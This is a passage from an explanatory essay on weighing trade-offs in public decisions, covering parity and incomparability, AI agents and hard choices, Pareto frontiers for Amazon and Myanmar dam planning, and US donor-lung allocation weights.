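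The philosopher John Broome prefers to explain such cases by vagueness. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs doesn't settle the matter. If "better" is vague in the same way, it may be neither true nor false that A is better than B. The argument's first premise, that A is definitely not better, would then not be true. *The small improvement argument* (2008) makes this objection and concludes that the argument fails to distinguish incomparable options from vague comparisons.

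Broome goes further and argues that vagueness and unranked options cannot coexist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that critics have found many counterexamples to the principle he relies on. A more modest argument is that everyone already accepts vagueness, so if it explains these cases, we don't need a new relation such as parity. Chang replies that people may settle a vague case however they like, as a charity may decide that "elderly" means over 65, but hard choices don't seem to be like that. This reply is weaker than it looks, because even if it is indeterminate which plan is better, the plans still differ enormously in what they do to the residents and the marsh, and that could explain why tossing a coin feels wrong.

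### Goodman's limit and Chang's proposal

Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that parity limits AI in a way that better technology won't fix. Machine learning needs an objective function, which, like a scalar reward, rates each result with a single number. One number can only be greater than, less than or equal to another, so no such function can represent two options as being on a par. Goodman concludes that AI cannot and should not resolve hard choices.

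Goodman also criticises *inverse reinforcement learning*, in which a system infers people's goals from their behaviour. If people sometimes form a preference only when they choose, no complete set of preferences exists beforehand for the system to infer.

Goodman's main example is an algorithm that scores job candidates. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that, in general, such scores can't be equally well calibrated for men and women and also give good candidates of both sexes the same average score and poor candidates of both sexes the same average score. Goodman infers that choosing between these definitions of fairness is a hard choice. But the proof shows only that the definitions conflict, and an employer might find one of them clearly better for a particular job. Plans B and D also conflict, since D spares more wetland, yet few people would call the choice between them hard.

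The claimed limit also applies only to systems with a single objective function, which can't represent unranked options. A system can instead use several functions without merging them.

In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang concludes that because machines already decide who qualifies for a mortgage and will make more such decisions, designers should build them to recognise hard choices and wait for a person's input. Chang thinks that people, unlike machines, can give themselves new reasons for choosing an option by committing to it. For instance, someone choosing between philosophy and law can commit to the intellectual excitement of philosophy. This gives them a new reason to become a philosopher, and they may then have most reason to do so.

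In Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026), the interviewer suggests that a machine without parity would go wrong only in hard cases. Chang compares such a machine to well-meaning parents who choose their child's career, spouse and city. None of the choices has to be bad, but the child becomes the person the parents wanted. According to Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, which reports a talk Chang gave in 2025, a machine that accurately predicted someone's commitments wouldn't avoid the problem. Chang argued that human and machine values will diverge unless the person actually commits.

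This argument is most convincing for decisions about one's own life. A town has no single will, so if the council commits to protecting the marsh, the residents it outvoted have not made that commitment. *Hard Choices* also holds that people can rationally *drift*, which means choosing an option without putting themselves behind it. Someone who lets a machine settle a hard choice could be drifting. They would miss a chance to shape who they are, but they wouldn't necessarily end up with a worse option.

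Chang is now trying to turn the idea into software. *The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, describes a one-year project she leads with the roboticist Nick Hawes, which uses simplified models. In one application, a recruitment system would flag candidates who are on a par. The hiring committee would then say which values matter most, and its answer would shape both the current decision and later ones. The team is also making a prototype app that uses a language model to help people recognise their own hard choices and consider what they could commit to. The UK's AI Security Institute lists the project among its grants, but the team does not appear to have published any results.

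### Why optimisation doesn't reveal a hard choice

Wang agrees that today's AI agents miss hard choices but thinks Chang and Goodman don't explain the harm clearly enough. His own account begins with optimisation. A system that maximises a weighted total can't treat two options as unranked, because the total requires completeness, meaning that each option is better than, worse than or equal to every other.

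Finding the Pareto frontier doesn't solve the problem, because options on the frontier can be easy to rank. Plan A and the €39m plan that saves one more hectare are one such pair. Another is Wang's example of a choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake.

The frontier also doesn't show whether two options are equally good or can't be ranked. Suppose equal weights were exactly right and B cost €22m a year instead of €24m. A and B would then tie at 67.5, and saving one more euro on either would make it the better option. If no weights were exactly right, saving that euro might not make either option better than the other, yet the frontier would be the same. Outranking methods leave some pairs unranked, but their thresholds alone don't show that a pair has no correct ranking.

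A system's uncertainty is no better as a test. If a model gives two actions a 50% chance each, it may rate them equally or lack information about them. Language models can write that a choice is hard, but Wang argues that no study has shown that they can distinguish options that cannot be ranked from equal or uncertain ones. Training them to do so would require reliable labels, which few people could provide.

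Wang describes three ways in which this failing could cause trouble:

- *Blockage*: many attempts to align AI with human values need exact weights for those values. If no exact weights are correct, these attempts can't succeed, even if every expert in ethics agrees with every other.
- *Untrustworthiness*: Sartre told of a student who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his mother. If the student had found this easy, people would have wondered what was wrong with him. Wang thinks they may distrust an AI agent that finds every choice easy.
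- *Unreliability*: someone who picks Lisbon over Barcelona for a holiday may prefer it, may have picked at random, or may have come to prefer it by thinking. A system trained on the choice alone can't tell which.

Untrustworthiness is the least persuasive of these. As Wang acknowledges, people have long relied on ordinary software that never identifies a choice as hard. They may care more about how well an AI system decides. Unreliability is a practical flaw that could affect any system trained on people's choices. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) also objects to treating preferences as an adequate account of human values, and proposes aligning AI with norms suited to its role. Wang replies that those norms can also produce hard choices.

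### The town with three sets of permissible weights

Wang outlines a possible remedy based on the work of the philosophers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who hold that two options are unranked if a reasonable person may prefer either one. Wang's AI agent would contain an *ensemble*, a group of reward models that each weigh the objectives in a different permissible way. The agent would prefer one option to another only if every model scored it higher. If the models' rankings conflicted, the agent would treat the choice as hard.

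Wang has not built or tested such an agent, but the town's figures show how it would work. Suppose three sets of weights are permissible, each giving the social, ecological, technological and economic weights in that order. A negative lead means the plan is behind. The figures in brackets apply if A's yearly cost falls by €1m.

| Weights | Order | A's lead over B | A's lead over C | B's lead over C |
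|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | A, B, C | 2.5 (3.75) | 5 (6.25) | 2.5 |
| 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | B, C, A | −6 (−5) | −2 (−1) | 4 |
| 0.35, 0.35, 0.15, 0.15 | C, A, B | 7.5 (8.25) | −5 (−4.25) | −12.5 |

In each pair, the option that leads depends on the weights, so the agent would leave A, B and C unranked. Cutting A's cost by €1m raises its total under all three sets of weights but reverses none of the leads, as the small-improvement argument requires. A large enough change would let the agent rank a pair. For example, if B cost more than €30m a year, A would lead B under every set.

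The agent would still rank many pairs. Under all three sets, B and C rank above D, although neither dominates it, and A ranks above the €39m plan. The agent can therefore use the ensemble to identify easy choices that the Pareto frontier leaves open.

Most machine learning ensembles combine predictions by voting, but voting here would produce a cycle in which each option loses to another, as it did for the three groups of residents with these same rankings.

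Averaging the three sets of weights would give a complete ranking, and it would make sense if one set were correct and the town thought each equally likely to be correct. C would lead with 65.3, followed by A with 64.7 and B with 63.3. Cutting A's cost by €1m would then put A first with 65.7. So the philosophical dispute affects the decision, because a €1m saving can settle the choice if the town merely doesn't know the right weights, but not if there are no right weights. The town can't tell from the figures which is true. Someone who thinks the options can't be ranked because "better" is vague could use the same three sets, treating each as one way of making the word precise.

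Unanimity also gives a sensible answer to a puzzle about risk posed by the philosopher Caspar Hare. Suppose two contractors' offers depend on a ground survey that is equally likely to pass or fail. The first contractor would build A after a pass and B after a fail, each for €1m a year less than planned. The second would build B after a pass and A after a fail, at full price. Whatever the survey finds, the first contractor's plan will not be better than the second's, because a saving of €1m a year is too small to decide between A and B. Yet Hare thinks people should take the first offer, because it gives the same chance of each plan for less money. Unanimity supports this choice, since every set of weights in the ensemble gives the first offer the higher expected total.

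### Who decides which weights are permissible

The result depends on which sets of weights the agent contains, so anyone who can declare one set unreasonable can eliminate a plan. If the town removes equal weights, both remaining sets rank C above A, and A is eliminated. If it removes the set that doubles the weight on outages, both remaining sets rank A above B, and B is eliminated. If it removes the set that favours outages and wetland, both remaining sets rank B above C, and C is eliminated.

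An ensemble with a single set of weights is an additive model. If every possible set is permissible, one plan ranks above another only when it dominates the other, which the agent could already see from the performance table. Wang does not say how to choose a point between these extremes.

Defenders can reply that people often agree on a range when they can't agree on a number. The three sets imply that an hour without power in the worst-served district is worth between €1m and €2.3m a year, and a hectare between €0.4m and €0.9m. A council could debate those ranges in public. It could also build them by asking residents to make simple choices between imaginary outcomes, keeping both possibilities open whenever residents can't answer.

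But the ensemble gives the range sharp edges. If A's cost rose to €31.9m a year, A and B would still be unranked, while at €32.1m B would be better under all three sets. It's hard to believe that the choice stops being difficult at exactly €32m, so the agent should treat cases near the edge with caution.

### Whether unranked options lead to bad series of choices

A *money pump* is a series of trades, each acceptable on its own, that leaves someone worse off than when they started. Suppose the council adopts A and then switches to B, which it may do if neither is better. Later it considers returning to A, which now costs €23m a year because the first contractor has left. B isn't better than this more expensive version of A, so the council may switch again. It then has its original plan but pays €1m a year more for it.

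*Money-Pump Arguments* uses arguments of this kind to defend the claim that rationality requires completeness, which unranked options violate. *There are no coherence theorems* replies that the conclusions of such arguments aren't theorems, because the arguments rely on substantive assumptions that may be false. In the town's case, the loss occurs only if the council ignores its earlier decisions.

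The council can prevent the loss by never switching to a plan that is worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up A at €22m, it would refuse A at €23m. Broome would similarly say that in choosing B over A, the council also chose B over any worse version of A. It may change its mind later, but only if it disowns the first choice. Chang would add that committing to B gives the council a new reason to stay with it.

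Critics can object that a council following this rule acts as if it had ranked B above the more expensive version of A, so it ends up with something like a complete ranking. That is partly true, but the ranking depends on what the council happened to choose first, and another council with the same values could have kept A. Whether that is a flaw depends on whether the first choice had a correct answer.

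On a stronger version of the argument, a rational agent wouldn't even move to a position from which it could end up worse off but not better off. The obvious reply is that an agent can safely make the earlier trades if it can rely on itself to refuse the last one. An AI planner can rely on itself to do this only if it remembers what it has turned down. A planner that started afresh every month, with no record of past decisions, could keep switching between A and B until the money ran out.

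### When a machine has to act anyway

Wang thinks asking a person is often too slow. A self-driving car may face many hard choices on one trip as it distributes risk among the people around it, and handing each one to the driver would be dangerous and defeat the purpose of automation. The same is probably true of automated trading and some medical and military systems. The town's council has months to choose a plan, but the software that later runs the grid may have seconds to decide which district loses power.

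Recognizing that the choice is hard may make little difference to a single decision of that kind. The software still has to act, and it may choose the same option it would have chosen using a fixed set of weights. It can at least avoid options that are worse under every permissible set of weights, and choose at random among the rest.

The benefit grows when similar decisions recur. Suppose the software must cut power to one of two districts 50 times, and a fixed set of weights always slightly favours the north. The south would lose power every time. If the software classed the choice as hard, it could alternate, and each district would lose power 25 times. A supporter of a single scale could get much the same result by adding a criterion for hours already lost, but only after noticing the problem. The software could also record its hard choices for the council to review later, and keep random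 picks out of the data used to teach future systems what people prefer.

Picking at random can cause trouble when decisions depend on each other. A car that chose at random every tenth of a second whether to pass an obstacle on the left or the right might hit the obstacle. Once the car has picked a side, it should usually keep to that side unless the situation changes.

In Wang's terms, none of this *resolves* a hard choice. An agent resolves one only by coming to prefer an option through deliberation, without learning any new facts. People do this by reconsidering what they want, and Sartre's student would have become a different person by doing so. Wang says no known AI system can revise its objectives in a comparable way, since even systems that modify their own rewards do so under rules that people designed. He assumes this without trying to prove it. A sceptic could answer that upbringing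 and biology also shape how people deliberate, so the difference may be one of degree.

Wang is unsure whether anyone should build an AI agent that could resolve hard choices. An agent that could change its objectives might change them in ways nobody wanted, and its decisions would be harder for people to explain. There may also be some trade-offs that only people should make. Wang also suggests, though, that if AI agents should ever be responsible for their choices, they would have to resolve the hard ones rather than pick at random, because a random pick doesn't follow from the agent's reasons. But the grid software doesn't have to be responsible, because the council can decide in advance that the two districts will take turns, and residents can hold the council responsible for that rule.

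## The case for showing the trade-offs and letting people choose

If the council decides in advance how the districts will take turns, and software does the switching, people make the value judgement and the software only applies it. The fourth view on weighing extends this division of labour to every decision that involves trade-offs. An AI system searches for plans, discards the dominated ones and shows what would be gained and lost under each of the rest. The people affected, or their representatives, then choose. They needn't agree beforehand on exchange rates or limits, or on whether the plans have a correct ranking.

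In the town, the AI planner would stop once it had found plans A, B and C, and show residents how they differ. For example, compared with A, plan C would leave the worst-served district without power for six fewer hours and save five more hectares of marsh, but it would cost the town €10m more a year and cover five percentage points less of its demand during a fault.

Supporters of this view argue that the residents should choose because they bear the losses. People also often work out what they want only when they see the available options. A resident who gave wetland the highest weight in a survey might reconsider after learning that plan C, which spares the most marsh, is also the most expensive.

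### How a computer finds the frontier

With four plans, the planner can compare every pair. That becomes impractical when a plan combines many yes-or-no choices, because each extra choice doubles the number of plans. Ten possible dams give 1,024 combinations, and a hundred give about 10³⁰.

Analysts can look for points on the frontier one at a time by maximising a weighted sum and repeating with different weights, but this misses balanced options such as the one that scored (4, 4). They can also set a limit on every criterion but one, optimise that one, and repeat with other limits. This can reach any part of the frontier, but with six criteria and ten levels for each limit it takes 100,000 runs. An evolutionary algorithm instead keeps a population of plans, combines and alters the better ones, and drops those that others dominate. Janus, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *Planning with emission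 models reduces the carbon footprint of new reservoirs*, point out that such algorithms are not guaranteed to come close to the true frontier and may miss parts of it.

A faster method works for dams because a river system branches like a tree. Suppose a river has a northern and a southern branch, with two possible dams on each. In the north, dam N1 would supply 3 units of power and do 2 units of harm, while N2 would supply 2 units of power and do 4 of harm. Building only N2 is worse on both counts than building only N1, and replacing N2 with N1 would improve the whole plan whatever gets built in the south. The computer can therefore discard that choice before combining northern and southern dams, which leaves three choices in the north (nothing, N1 or both dams). If none of the four southern choices can be discarded in the same way, the computer has 12 combinations to check instead of 16.

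The saving is small here, but it recurs wherever two branches meet. *Reducing greenhouse gas emissions of Amazon hydropower with strategic dam planning* (Almeida, Shi and colleagues, 2019) computed the exact frontier between generating capacity and greenhouse gas emissions for 351 proposed dams. The computation took less than ten minutes, even though there are about 10¹⁰⁵ combinations of dams.

Finding the exact frontier becomes impractical with more criteria, because too many partial plans remain at each junction. The algorithm that Janus and colleagues used therefore treats plans as equivalent if their results differ by less than a chosen margin. It guarantees that the approximate frontier stays within that margin of the true one. A smaller margin increases the computing time, but at a manageable rate.

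The frontier also grows as criteria are added, because each new criterion makes it less likely that one plan dominates another. On outages and cost alone, B dominates C, and only A and B remain. Adding wetland returns C to the frontier, and D would return too if the town counted speed of construction and D was the quickest to build. For 1,000 imaginary plans whose rankings on each criterion are random and independent, the frontier contains about 7 plans on average with two criteria, 29 with three and 270 with six. Real criteria are seldom independent, and the frontier is smaller if they mostly agree and larger if they conflict.

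Nobody can sensibly choose among 270 plans by reading a table. In *MCDA for sustainability assessment*, Brand-Daniels, Naegler and colleagues (2022) warn that optimising several objectives can produce more options than decision-makers can handle. For sustainability decisions, the researchers prefer methods that start from a short list. But somebody has to draw up that list, and they may leave out a good plan.

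### Dams in the Amazon

In *Reducing adverse impacts of Amazon hydropower expansion*, Flecker, Shi and colleagues (2022) searched for the combinations of dams across the whole Amazon basin that would do the least environmental harm at each level of generating capacity. The basin has 158 dams in operation or under construction and another 351 proposed, which makes 2⁵⁰⁹ possible combinations, or about 10¹⁵³. They assessed harm on five criteria: river flow, the connectivity of the river network, sediment transport, fish diversity and greenhouse gas emissions. They chose these five because they could estimate them at every site.

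Optimising for one criterion can do great damage on another. Dams high in the Andes, far from the river's mouth, are best for keeping the river network connected because each cuts off only a short stretch. But Andean rivers carry most of the sediment that feeds the floodplains downstream, so those sites rarely appear in the best combinations for sediment. At a total capacity of 80 gigawatts, the best combination for connectivity traps far more sediment than the best one for sediment. About 60% of the proposed dams appear in every optimal combination for some criteria and in none for others.

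When Flecker and colleagues included all five criteria, few dams still appeared in most of the optimal combinations. They found about 30 optimal combinations with a capacity close to 80 gigawatts, and their effects on the river differed enormously. So the search cannot give governments a list of good dams, because whether a dam belongs in a plan depends on which harms people most want to avoid and on what else gets built.

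The study also estimated what the Amazon countries lost by not coordinating. Between 1914, when the first dam in the basin was built, and 2012, the river network lost less than 10% of its connectivity. Three huge projects then increased fragmentation by nearly 40% within a decade: Santo Antônio and Jirau on the Madeira River, and Belo Monte on the Xingu. With coordinated planning, the countries could have had up to four times as much hydropower for the same loss of connectivity. This figure is the worst case, because the existing dams are much closer to the frontier on the other criteria.

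The best combinations also depend on the area the search covers. Of 114 dams proposed in three western sub-basins, 36 appear in at least half of the optimal combinations when the goal is to preserve sediment in that region alone, but only 21 do when the search covers the whole basin. On the Tapajós, an eastern river that carries little sediment, the number rises from 70 to 142 of 144 proposed dams. A plan to protect sediment across the Amazon would therefore put many dams on the Tapajós, and the people living there could fairly ask who had agreed to it.

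The study's only goals are generating capacity and the five environmental criteria, so it leaves out construction costs, earthquake risk, the length of power lines and the number of people who would lose their homes. Co-author Almeida points out in the Cary Institute's *Reducing negative impacts of Amazon hydropower expansion on people and nature* (2022) that the environmental criteria matter to people too, since sediment fertilises crops and fish provide food and income. But none of the five criteria measures what a family loses when a reservoir floods its house. Carla Gomes, another co-author, told Mongabay, an environmental news site, that the model is an initial filter and no substitute for fieldwork with traditional communities.

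Even a first filter can do harm if it leaves out a criterion. Suppose a model doesn't count flooded villages, and one combination of dams floods none but traps slightly more sediment than another and is no better on anything else the model measures. The model would discard it as dominated, and local people would never learn that it existed. It's safer to use such a search to remove the most damaging combinations, which is the use Flecker and colleagues emphasise, and to keep those just behind the frontier.

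A frontier also includes only the kinds of options that someone thought to consider. Philip Fearnside, a researcher at Brazil's National Institute of Amazonian Research, told Mongabay that Brazil should reject every Amazon hydropower plant above 10 megawatts and build wind and solar power instead. Someone who agrees with him will see little point in choosing among 30 ways to reach 80 gigawatts of hydropower.

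### Reservoirs in Myanmar

Janus and colleagues applied an algorithm from the same family to Myanmar's hydropower. Their criteria were yearly output, the output available even in dry weeks, greenhouse gas emissions, and the areas of farmland and forest flooded. The reservoirs of Myanmar's existing plants emit about 52 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per kilowatt-hour. A different selection of sites could have produced the same electricity while emitting about 3 grams per kilowatt-hour and flooding 239 fewer square kilometres of farmland and forest.

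That selection relies mainly on run-of-river plants, which use a river's flow without storing much water. Janus and colleagues assumed that such plants flood no farmland or forest and emit 3 grams per kilowatt-hour, so the size of the improvement depends partly on those assumptions. At high levels of output, the search also favoured dams on the N Mai River when reservoir emissions came from a detailed model of each reservoir, but dams on the Shweli when they came from standard factors for each climate zone. The estimates for the other four criteria were the same in both searches. People choosing from one frontier would therefore be offered different rivers than people choosing from the other, because of a technical decision they might never hear about.

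Neither Flecker and colleagues nor Janus and colleagues report that a government has used such a frontier to choose its dams. According to the Amazon study, countries generally plan hydropower nationally, although Brazil has begun to assess whole sub-basins. In Myanmar, where the army seized power in 2021, officials could adopt the best plan on the frontier without consulting anyone whose land it would flood.

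### Public weights for donor lungs

People can also take part by setting the weights that a computer applies. The United States does this for donor lungs. *A comprehensive simulation framework for evaluating U.S. lung allocation policies* gives the formula used from 2005 to 2023, which scored patients by how long they could expect to live with and without a transplant. A day of expected life lost on the waiting list counted twice as much as a day gained after a transplant. But hard boundaries, such as distance from the donor's hospital, determined which group of patients received offers first.

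On 9 March 2023, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the national rules, replaced the groups with a single composite score. It had begun collecting views on the weights in 2020. That August, members of the transplant community compared the attributes in pairs, using the analytic hierarchy process (OPTN, 2020). Hundreds took part, according to Alcorn, who presented the work at a conference on that method. Minutes show that the lung committee discussed exchange rates between attributes that October, before its members repeated the exercise (OPTN, 2020). The results informed the committee's decision but did not settle it.

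OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) gives the weights before and after a later change, as percentages of the available points:

| Attribute | Before May 2026 | Since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of dying on the waiting list within a year | 25 | 23.61 |
| Expected survival in the five years after a transplant | 25 | 23.61 |
| Biology that makes a match harder (blood type, antibodies, height) | 15 | 14.17 |
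| Access (under 18, or a past living donor) | 25 | 23.61 |
| Placement efficiency (distance from the donor) | 10 | 15 |

The formulas behind these weights contain further value judgements. Under the original weights, someone with no chance of surviving on the waiting list got all 25 points for urgency, while someone expected to live for half of the coming year got about 4. The score therefore favours the very sickest much more strongly than a linear scale would. Being under 18 was worth 20 points, four times as much as having donated an organ.

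Modelling had suggested that patients with type O blood would get more transplants under the new score, but OPTN's *Modify Lung Allocation by Blood Type* (2023) reports that they got fewer. These patients can accept lungs only from type O donors, but type O lungs can also go to patients with other blood types. The simulation used to develop the policy contained an error, as Lyden, Valapour and colleagues (2025) explain in *Impact of the lung allocation system score modification by blood type*, so the people who set the weights had been misinformed about their effects.

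OPTN corrected the score on 27 September 2023. UNOS, which ran the system for OPTN, lists the new points in its *Implementation notice* (2023) as 5 for type O, about 2.2 for type B, 0.3 for type A and none for type AB. HRSA, the federal agency that oversees OPTN, reports in *Lung Transplants for Blood Type O Increase* that lung transplants for type O patients rose by 11.6% over the next three months. Lyden and colleagues estimate that the corrected score would have given type O patients about 58 more transplants and prevented about five deaths among them. The correction did not increase the supply of lungs, so most of those transplants would otherwise have gone to other patients.

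The new system seems to have improved results overall. *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* (2026), a review of the early evidence, reports more transplants and fewer deaths on the waiting list. A frontier that showed only total deaths would not have revealed the harm to type O patients either, because the total can fall while one group does worse.

### The dispute over distance

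In October 2025, HRSA documented a rise in lungs placed outside the score's order. On 20 November, OPTN's board used an emergency procedure to raise the weight of placement efficiency from 10% to 15% and cut the other weights in proportion. The board wanted to shorten journeys and simplify placement so organisations would follow the ranking more often. This is a serious reason, because the public's weights have little effect if organisations don't follow the ranking.

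The change is much larger than the increase in weight, because the board also replaced the formula that turns distance into points. Before, a patient 1,000 nautical miles from the donor got about 1.3 points less than one 400 miles away. The gap is now 9 points. Distance in that range counts about seven times as much as it did, although its weight has risen by only half. Within that range, about 315 extra miles cancel the 4.72 points a patient now gets for having type O blood. Someone asked only whether distance should count for 10% or 15% would not have known this.

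The Lung Transplant Foundation's *An Urgent Advocacy Update on Lung Allocation Changes* objects that the lung committee unanimously opposed the change and that the board did not consult the public beforehand. In comments on OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, two transplant directors in Florida argued that hospitals unwilling to travel can already decline distant offers. They fear that older patients with scarred lungs, who may need organs from far away, will wait longer and die more often. RT Magazine reports that a study modelling the new weights found they affected nearly 24% of the highest-priority patients, with type O patients among those who lost most.

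The new weights took effect in May 2026, and the public could comment until 3 July. They lapse after twelve months unless the board makes them permanent or replaces them.

Publishing the weights made this dispute possible. In *Ethical considerations of continuous distribution in organ allocation*, OPTN's ethics committee had expected the composite score to make it clearer how attributes are weighed against each other. Patients could see exactly which points they had lost and who had made that decision. But the board could still override weights developed through years of consultation, so participation gave the public evidence and arguments but not the power to decide.

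### Choosing a rule by its results

According to Wang, Bertsimas and colleagues used historical records to simulate hundreds of rules for allocating donor livers, drawn from seven types of scheme. For each rule, they recorded total deaths, regional differences in access, transport distances and how transplants were distributed by severity of illness. They then plotted the frontier and left the choice of rule to policymakers.

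In the lung exercise, participants had to judge the importance of attributes such as blood type. With the liver frontier, policymakers can compare the effects of each rule, such as how many more people would die if access were more equal across regions. Comparing effects seems better, because few people can work out in their heads how an extra 5% for distance would change the number of deaths. But it depends just as heavily on the simulation, and the lung case shows how relying on one can go wrong.

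Some participants might also refuse a point on the frontier. *Dynamic Pooling and Regional Participation in Deceased-Donor Organ Allocation* (Okada, 2026) models regions that can either share a waiting list or keep their own. Sharing wastes fewer organs, because an organ with no suitable patient nearby can go elsewhere. But a rule that treats all patients alike may send so many organs out of a region with plenty of donors that its patients would be better off if it left the shared list. Okada's algorithm searches for the best rule that leaves every region at least about as well off as it would be alone.

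That condition makes cooperation stable, but it also protects whatever advantage a region starts with. A patient in a region with few donors could object that where people live shouldn't affect their chance of getting a liver. The same issue would arise in the Amazon, where Flecker and colleagues call for international cooperation. Countries are unlikely to give up their best dam sites for the good of the whole basin unless they get something in return.

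### Weak comparability and social multi-criteria evaluation

In a 1998 paper, Joan Martinez-Alier, Giuseppe Munda and John O'Neill gave this view a philosophical basis, which they called *weak comparability*. Under strong comparability, one standard ranks all the options. Under weak comparability, people disagree about which standard to use and no higher standard settles the matter, but they can still compare the options and give reasons for choosing one. In the town, plan A is best for a cheap supply, B for a reliable one and C for protecting the marsh. Chang's parity differs because it concerns two options that people judge by the same standard.

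Munda later developed a procedure called *social multi-criteria evaluation*. Researchers first study the history of a dispute and interview people to find out who has a stake in it and what they want. They use these concerns to draw up options and criteria, and fill in a performance table. They also make a second table that shows how each group regards each option. For the town it might look like this (the groups and their opinions are invented):

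| Group | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents of the worst-served district | Poor | Very good | Good |
| Anglers and birdwatchers | Good | Very bad | Very good |
| Local employers | Very good | Good | Poor |

The table shows that B is the only plan any group finds very bad, which a weighted total would hide. The first two groups could form a coalition behind C, which both consider good or better. The employers would lose out, but the town could look for a way to reduce their losses. The table helps people find a compromise, but it doesn't show that the compromise is right. If the employers threatened to leave and the birdwatchers did not, C might lose support for reasons unrelated to its merits.

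Gonzalo Gamboa and Munda used the procedure in a 2007 study of where to put wind farms in Catalonia. They compared several layouts and the option of building nothing on criteria that included local income, visual impact and avoided emissions. Separately, they examined how the people involved regarded the layouts. They were looking for an acceptable compromise rather than an optimum. Including the option to build nothing matters because a frontier made up only of wind farms would have ruled out having none.

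Studies like this are slow. Brand-Daniels and colleagues count the effort of identifying the people affected and organising their participation among the main obstacles to using multi-criteria methods. That effort may be worthwhile for a wind farm that will stand for 25 years, but hardly for deciding which street gets new cables first.

### Whether choosing is only weighing by another name

A supporter of a single scale can object that residents who pick a plan from the frontier are still weighing the criteria, but without stating their weights. Suppose they choose B over A and value marsh and cover at the rates that equal weights imply. A's smaller loss of marsh and lower cost are then worth €16m a year and B's extra cover €6m, so the choice makes sense only if the eight hours of power that B adds are worth at least €10m, or €1.25m per hour.

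This is a good reason for the planner to work out that figure and show it to the residents before the choice becomes final. If they recently refused to spend €0.5m to spare the same district an hour without power, they should explain the difference or change one of the decisions. But the choice sets only a minimum, and the residents need not have had any rate in mind. One may have backed B for the sake of a clinic and another because she distrusts the wider grid. They can agree on a plan without agreeing on what an hour is worth. (They may also fail to agree, since majority votes between three plans can go round in a circle.)

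The objection is stronger against the people who draw the frontier. They choose the criteria, the area to search and how to measure each result. The Amazon and Myanmar studies show that all three choices can change which dams look best. If a frontier contains hundreds of plans, they may also choose the handful that everyone else sees. A planner that favoured C could present it between a plan that destroyed the whole marsh and one that cost €60m a year.

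Flecker and colleagues built an interactive tool that lets people explore the frontier themselves. That helps users who have the time and skill, but most people will see only what someone else has selected. The town could let each group of residents add one plan to the short list and publish the rule the planner used to choose the rest. That would limit the planner's influence without requiring everyone to study hundreds of plans.

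### Who gets to choose

People who respond to consultations are rarely typical of those affected. During the dispute over lung allocation, the Lung Transplant Foundation's *Protect Fair Lung Transplant Allocation* (2026) offered supporters a template letter they could personalise and submit in less than a minute. This is ordinary campaigning, and the letter's arguments may be sound, but the number of comments reflects how well a group has organised more than what the public thinks. Patients whose doctors never put them on the waiting list are unlikely to have heard of the campaign.

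Munda accepts much of this. He argues that researchers shouldn't simply adopt what participants say, because powerful groups can dominate a meeting and some of the people affected can't or won't come. He would base weights on ethical positions that people can state and debate, such as equal weight for each dimension, and then check how much the ranking depends on them. This protects people who are absent, but it gives researchers considerable power because they choose which positions to test.

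Choosing participants by lot would produce a fairer sample, but it wouldn't protect minorities. If a tenth of the town lived in the worst-served district, a panel of 100 residents would include about ten of them, and the other 90 could vote for A because it was cheap, still leaving the same people without power for 12 hours a year. If the town thinks nobody should have to accept that, it needs to set a limit on outages before the vote.

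Future people and animals cannot take part. The performance table gives them some protection, because it includes the marsh whether or not anyone at the meeting cares about herons. But the participants decide how much that column counts. Some countries appoint guardians. In 2017, New Zealand's parliament recognised the Whanganui River as a legal person and provided for two people to speak for it. A guardian ensures that someone raises the river's interests, but people still have to decide what those interests are and how much they should count.

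The town could also ask which plan leaves later generations the most choice. Plans A and C would keep most of the marsh, and future residents could still build on it if they thought the power was worth more. If the town chose B, future residents could not easily get the marsh back. That counts in favour of A and C but isn't conclusive, because those plans would also leave future residents with a less reliable power supply.

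### Decisions that cannot wait

Donor lungs don't last long outside the body, so a panel couldn't meet each time a pair became available. People can instead choose a rule in advance, as they do with the lung score, and leave the computer to apply it. The town could do the same for its grid. The planner would simulate a few hundred rules for deciding which district loses power, show the frontier between total outages and the hours without power in the worst-served district, and let the council choose a rule.

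This works only as well as people can foresee what a rule will do. Some patients don't fit the formula, so hospitals can ask a review board to approve an exception to the lung score. Errors in the rule itself are harder to catch, because each decision looks correct when checked against the published weights. OPTN found the disadvantage to type O patients by comparing results across blood types, and corrected the score 202 days after its launch. A council that lets software cut power by a fixed rule should therefore check each district's results regularly, and decide beforehand what would make it suspend the rule.

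## How far a ranking depends on the method

Two methods have already ranked the town's plans differently, though no resident changed their mind. With equal weights, plan A had the highest weighted total, but PROMETHEE, which compares plans in pairs, put plan B first. Before adopting a winner, the council needs to know whether it won because of what residents value or because of how an analyst processed the figures. One test is to keep the values fixed and change something that shouldn't matter, such as how many rows of the table describe the same concern, because any change in the order would then come from the procedure.

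### Weights that ignore the range

A weight in the additive model applies to a particular range of results, so it should shrink when the range does. People tend to adjust it too little. In a 1976 experiment by Levin, Kim and Corry, college students assessed other students from their mid-term and final exam grades, and changing the range of the grades had no effect on the weights. Later researchers measured the adjustment with a range sensitivity index, which is 1 for full adjustment and 0 for none. *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (von Nitzsch and Weber, 1993) tested two weighting methods and found too little adjustment with both. *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) reports that the index in that study averaged 0.34.

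How an analyst asks for weights makes a large difference. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* reports two experiments comparing direct ratings of importance, swing weighting and trade-off questions, which ask how much of one thing a person would give up for more of another. Monat gives the range sensitivity index as 0.12 for direct ratings, 0.62 for swing weighting and between 0.63 and 0.78 for trade-offs.

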